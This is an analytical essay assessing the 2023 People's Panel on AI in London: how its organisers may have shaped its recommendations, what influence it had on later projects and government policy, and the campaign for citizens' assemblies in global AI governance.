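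The organisers' cause could influence the results without anyone telling members what to say. The organisers had asked the panel to work out how people should be involved, and the Fringe had supplied speakers who favoured involving them. One speaker, Marietje Schaake, signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for "a wider range of voices" in AI policy. Other signatories included Responsible AI UK, where another speaker, Jack Stilgoe, worked, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which advised on the panel. Connected by Data had also invited readers of its first bulletin to volunteer as expert witnesses, which was likely to attract people who already sympathised with the project.

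In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) describe organisers steering members in a different direction. They attended every session of two panels, the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds and the Belgian panel on AI, and argue that both built support for policies friendly to big technology companies. The Commission asked its 150 members how to develop "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether to develop them. The organisers showed members a promotional video from Renault, and nobody offered a critical view of it. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned penalties, and only one mentioned binding legislation. In Belgium, the experts who introduced the subject were mostly positive about AI, with exceptions such as deepfakes, and the organisers stressed that Europe was "lagging behind".

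Petit and Oleart cannot show what the members would have said under other organisers, and they were critical of such panels in general. But the pattern they describe is plausible, and it should apply to campaigners as much as to governments. In London, the members heard the case for participation, enjoyed taking part and then recommended more participation.

The organisers' best defence is that an outside firm, Hopkins Van Mil, facilitated the panel's discussions and wrote up its findings. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends that a team at arm's length from the commissioning body run a deliberation and have the final say on the process. The project did less well on some of the OECD's other recommendations, which say that members should hear a wide range of evidence, including from speakers they have chosen, and should normally meet in person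 for at least four full days. The panel had two full days and two partial ones, and most of its speakers came from the Fringe's programme.

Members wrote that the public should be involved because citizens "can do jury service" and "are already trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions". This is a good answer to the objection that lay people can't handle a difficult subject. Janet added that members might not know the technology but could still ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?" Another member, Margaret Colling, said in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that the public could form opinions on anything affecting daily life "if given the relevant information".

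But a jury hears from both sides, and each side's lawyer looks for flaws in the other's case. Nobody did that for the panel on the question of public participation. The panel's members had also volunteered, whereas jurors are summoned.

Members' differences with Connected by Data are the strongest evidence that they thought for themselves. They wanted more on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed parts of a summit that the open letter had called a missed opportunity, and asked for awareness raising despite Davies's doubts about communication campaigns. Their wish for tougher rules matches wider opinion. The AI Fringe paper cites a YouGov poll and a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, both showing overwhelming public support for strong regulation. The recommendations on participation have no such support from outside the panel, so they are weaker evidence of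 what the public would want.

They were also the easiest for the audience to praise. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told panel members that their "crucial point" was the need to involve people. In the remarks Davies quotes, Walker did not mention a training fund that techUK's member companies might have to pay into.

In their chapter of the Fringe paper, the organisers cautioned that no group can speak for the whole public and that panel members did not agree on every point, but the chapter doesn't list the disagreements. A count of votes beside each recommendation, like the one Oregon's medical marijuana panel gave voters, would have shown whether all 11 members or only six wanted employers to pay for retraining.

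## What influence the panel had and how its method was taken up

Many people listened to the panel, a few cited it, and its organisers reused parts of the project in later work. It is much harder to show that the panel changed any policy.

### Audiences and citations

The audience at Friends House responded warmly. One attendee called the panel's work "an extraordinarily valuable gift to all of us in the tech community". Another found it "very humbling" to hear members talk about jobs, education and disabled neighbours, and realised how lost in detail the experts had become. Connected by Data published both remarks without names, and neither includes a promise to act. Davies had also asked the audience how they could bring the public into their own future work, which was a better test of the panel's influence than asking what they liked.

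Panel members were then invited to other events. On 6 December 2023, two of them, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, where they presented the recommendations and talked with techUK's Sue Daley about taking part in the panel. This counts for more than the applause in November, because techUK had had a month to think and still gave them the opening slot. In January, Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and other members joined a Connected by Data workshop on technology in schools.

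In March 2024 Margaret Colling spoke at AI UK, the Alan Turing Institute's annual conference, alongside Helena Hollis of Connected by Data. *AI UK Conference* (Hollis, 2024) describes a session that presented the panel and AutSpaces, a project built with autistic people, as two ways of involving the public. Hollis argued that starting with the question of what life people want, as the panel had asked speakers to do, also brings more people in, because anyone can answer it.

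Most members wanted to carry on after the week in London. The organisers had not planned for this, but Connected by Data agreed to support monthly Zoom meetings until the end of March 2024 and looked for sponsors to pay for more. This gave members part of what they had asked for in their fifth recommendation, but only for a few months and with no decision to contribute to.

The AI Fringe paper of February 2024 cited the panel most prominently, giving it its own chapter alongside those from industry, academia and civil society. The civil society chapter also quoted the panel's second recommendation in support of public participation in regulation. Neither is independent evidence of influence, because Connected by Data was on the paper's editorial team and contributed to the civil society chapter, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the panel's advisers, edited that chapter.

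Global Action Plan mentioned the panel in a write-up of its event on AI and climate change. This is better evidence because the group had no role in the panel, but the mention was minor. Davies reported it to subscribers in November 2023 and asked them to send in other examples. The next bulletin, three months later, listed no more from anyone unconnected with the project.

### Public Voices in AI and the bus stop campaign

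The panel had its clearest effect on Public Voices in AI, a £1 million research programme that the University of Sheffield led from April 2024 to March 2025. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, the panel inspired the researchers to commission a public advisory group, which Connected by Data ran.

Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* explains that the organisers chose the group by application rather than by lottery. They invited people who had already taken part in public engagement on AI to apply, and picked six from different places and backgrounds. The six met regularly on Zoom to comment on the programme's research. They could not claim to resemble the public, as a lottery panel might, but they had experience, several months to work, and researchers waiting for their advice.

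The two panels shared members. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), the advisory group wrote that "some of us" had sat on the 2023 panel. Connected by Data identifies Margaret Colling as one of them. The group also included Sharif, a full-time carer in Leeds, and Adam, a consultant wargamer in Kent. Both first names appear on the 2023 list, so three of the six members probably served on both panels. Another member came from Belfast; Northern Ireland had not been represented in 2023.

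In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Oman credits the group's advice with the decision to publish research findings as a webtoon, a digital comic designed for scrolling. In November 2024 the group also gave officials from the government's technology department its views on early designs for a "digital centre of government". Connected by Data records that the session took place, but not what the officials did with the advice.

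Susan Oman's own research for the programme suggests caution in judging panels like these. She and Sara Cannizzaro examined 320 pieces of evidence about public attitudes to AI and found that researchers who were positive about AI tended to find a positive public, and critics a worried one.

The webtoons grew into Let's Talk AI, an awareness campaign that Oman's team launched in April 2026 on social media and at bus stops in three pilot areas. According to the University of Sheffield, using bus stops was Colling's idea. She is a retired librarian who came across the 2023 panel while volunteering in a tea shop, and she wanted to reach people who would never go to a conference or a webinar. Oman sees "a clear line of impact" from the panel to the campaign. That seems fair for Colling's part, since the panel introduced her to the subject, but the stories came from six months of research and community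 workshops, and a research council paid for the campaign.

The people and working relationships from the panel lasted better than its method did. Connected by Data's annual report lists the advisory group and the campaign as "ripples" from 2023, but neither was another deliberative review, and the report does not mention anyone sending another lottery-chosen panel to judge a conference.

### What happened in government

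There is no known UK government response to the panel's recommendations.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, spoke at the same AI UK conference as Colling in March 2024. Computer Weekly reported that, when asked about opportunities for meaningful public engagement, she said she did not know of any consultation process that would provide it, but that one would be "very interesting". The panel was not a government process. But McLean had attended the Bletchley summit four months earlier, and her reported answer did not mention the panel as an example to build on. At its own event in March, Connected by Data listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously among the remaining challenges.

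The AI Fringe paper's foreword welcomed signs of the Fringe's concerns, including bias, privacy and skills, in the government's response to its AI white paper consultation. But these were common in AI policy well before the Fringe, and the foreword does not credit the panel.

In July 2025, Connected by Data sent the government an open letter on behalf of 70 academics, campaigners and community members, calling for AI education for all citizens. Its *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens* (2025) reproduces the reply from Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government. Clark agreed that preparing the country for AI "requires more than technical training" and passed the request for a meeting to officials. In early 2026, the government launched an AI Skills Hub. Connected by Data said the government had not involved community groups, and more than 100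 people signed a second letter, which had received no reply when the annual report came out. The letters had much the same aim as the panel's third recommendation, but they were ordinary lobbying.

The first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, also overlapped with the panel's recommendations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together, alongside companies, civil society and academics. But the Dialogue is a place for governments to talk, not the governing body the panel wanted.

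In the UK, the Government Digital Service (GDS) set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met on 2 March 2026. GDS named Jeni Tennison, the founder of Connected by Data, as chair, and ministers attend the panel's meetings. This gives Connected by Data, which convened the 2023 panel, real access to government. But the GDS panel is made up of experts, so it looks more like the roundtables in the 2023 panel's second recommendation than like the citizens those roundtables were supposed to inform. It works with the team behind a transparency standard that sets out what departments must share about the algorithms they use, according to GDS (2026).

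On jobs, the ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) set the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The minister accepted that this would work only "if we support people through the changes".

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 | Link to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Global governing body | The UN Dialogue includes every member state but does not govern AI | None known |
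| 2. Citizens at the centre of UK governance | Experts advise GDS; a People's Panel on digital ID was due to meet between May and July | Tennison chairs the first and helps oversee the second, but no known link to the recommendation |
| 3. Awareness of AI | Let's Talk AI is a pilot in three areas, and its leaders want government backing | Strong: a panel member champions it and shaped it |
| 4. Help for workers | A minister acknowledges that people need support | None known |
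| 5. Continued national conversation | Organisers supported the panel until March 2024; some members joined later projects | Direct, but through the organisers |
| 6. Shared vision of life with AI | Too general to check | None known |
| 7. Transparency | Departments must share information about their algorithms; this is narrower than a flight recorder for AI models | None known |

The links are strongest where members and organisers could do the work themselves. They disappear where a government or a company had to act.

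### Nobody had promised to answer

Before the panel met, no minister, regulator or summit organiser had agreed to respond to it. Campaigners for public participation now use the term "docking" for connecting a public deliberation to an institution that can act on its results. In 2023, docking might have meant that the technology secretary agreed in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date and give reasons for any she rejected. She would not have had to accept any of them, but officials would have had to read them, and panel members and journalists could have checked whether she had answered.

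*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) sets out a framework for judging how democratic a decision about AI is. It describes a hypothetical UK assembly of 100 people who deliberate for 60 hours, with a government commitment to respond. The People's Panel had 11 members and far less time. A larger assembly would probably produce better recommendations, but a government could ignore them almost as easily. The London organisers most needed a government commitment to respond, which they could not supply on their own.

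There is clearer evidence of influence for Connected by Data's later work than for the 2023 panel. In autumn 2025 the organisation ran Have Your Say, in which more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI in education, using a workshop kit that their teachers could run. The Department for Education paid part of the cost and was revising its safety standards for AI products used in schools. It published the new standards in January 2026, and Fay Skevington, a department official, said the students' views had "directly informed" them. That statement comes from Connected by Data's annual report and does not identify which rules changed, but there is no similar statement linking the 2023 panel to a particular document.

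Docking a panel, or tying it to a sponsor that promises to respond, reduces its independence because the sponsor will also want to choose the question, as the European Commission did for its panel on virtual worlds. The People's Panel could speak freely about the Bletchley summit partly because the summit's organisers had no stake in the panel.

A 2025 study of public comment on AI policy in Australia, Colombia and the United States showed that even when governments ask for people's views, they can fail to listen. Asking is therefore more useful if the government commits in advance to replying to whatever the public recommends.

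### Later summits and the Citizens' Track

On the day of the verdict, Davies asked whether the public could have a greater role in the next summits, in South Korea and France. Connected by Data returned to the question in September 2024, in a set of options for a global citizens' assembly on AI. One option expanded the deliberative review:

1. Panels in different regions of the world would meet online for four to six weeks.
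2. Citizen rapporteurs, whose job is to follow a meeting and report back on it, would attend the summit.
3. A public review would follow the summit.

This would fix much of what went wrong in London. Members would have weeks to learn and would come from more than one country, and rapporteurs would attend the governments' talks. But the rapporteurs could attend only if the host let them in, and the Bletchley hosts had deliberately kept numbers down. Online panels would be harder for people with poor connections and less intense than the week in London. The review would also appear after the leaders had gone home, when the next host might already be planning something different.

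Connected by Data's main contribution at the Paris summit in 2025 and the Delhi summit in 2026 was helping to convene the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), where researchers and practitioners compare ways of involving the public. The Delhi edition covered more than 90 studies and projects and reached over 250 participants. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, called it the "only participatory, community led space" at the summit for issues missing from the main agenda. If she is right, Delhi had no equivalent of the People's Panel.

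The most ambitious successor is the Citizens' Track, a campaign to build public deliberation into international AI governance. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes its kick-off meeting in March, where Davies proposed a position paper, a collection of cases and a presence in Geneva. All three were ready by July. In the summary of the white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of global AI governance to create "docking points" where they would hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberation. Under the proposal, funders would pay for community assemblies and for the institutions linking them to global meetings, and practitioners would supply evidence and materials. Asking leaders to "engage with" results is a looser demand than asking for a written reply, and a diplomat could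 meet it by attending a panel discussion.

The accompanying case book describes more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), they involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. The projects are good evidence that the public can discuss AI, but the number of participants does not show how often anyone acted on what they said.

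Davies lists the People's Panel among the earlier projects on which the Citizens' Track builds, and he adds that each partner could probably produce its own list (Connected by Data), so the panel was one of many precursors. Landemore and her co-authors had already proposed a global assembly before the panel met. Landemore and Audrey Tang develop that idea in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that AI companies and governments would slow down together if each could trust the others to do so, and that a citizens' assembly independent of them all could help provide that trust.

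Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to create a mandate for public participation in future sessions of the Dialogue. The campaigners launched the white paper in July at a breakfast roundtable, one of the Dialogue's official side events, so they were still outside the main meeting, much as the panel had been in 2023. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

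The other is the next AI summit, which will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Before they fixed the date, Swiss officials told a meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* that the format was still open and that they were working out how to make the summit inclusive. The Swiss foreign ministry also gave the Citizens' Track some of its seed funding, the most promising sign so far that a host might agree to link its summit to the track. But a Swiss promise to answer the public would not bind later hosts, because the summits still depend on agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, as the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out.

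Money is the more immediate problem. Davies wrote after the Geneva launch that the campaign's next steps had no dedicated budget, although he hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next UN Dialogue. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI was inviting people to workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for those assemblies. Its 31 listed supporters included Missions Publiques, which had helped run the Belgian panel, but no government or AI company. Connected by Data, the track's interim secretariat, was starting to plan for its own closure.
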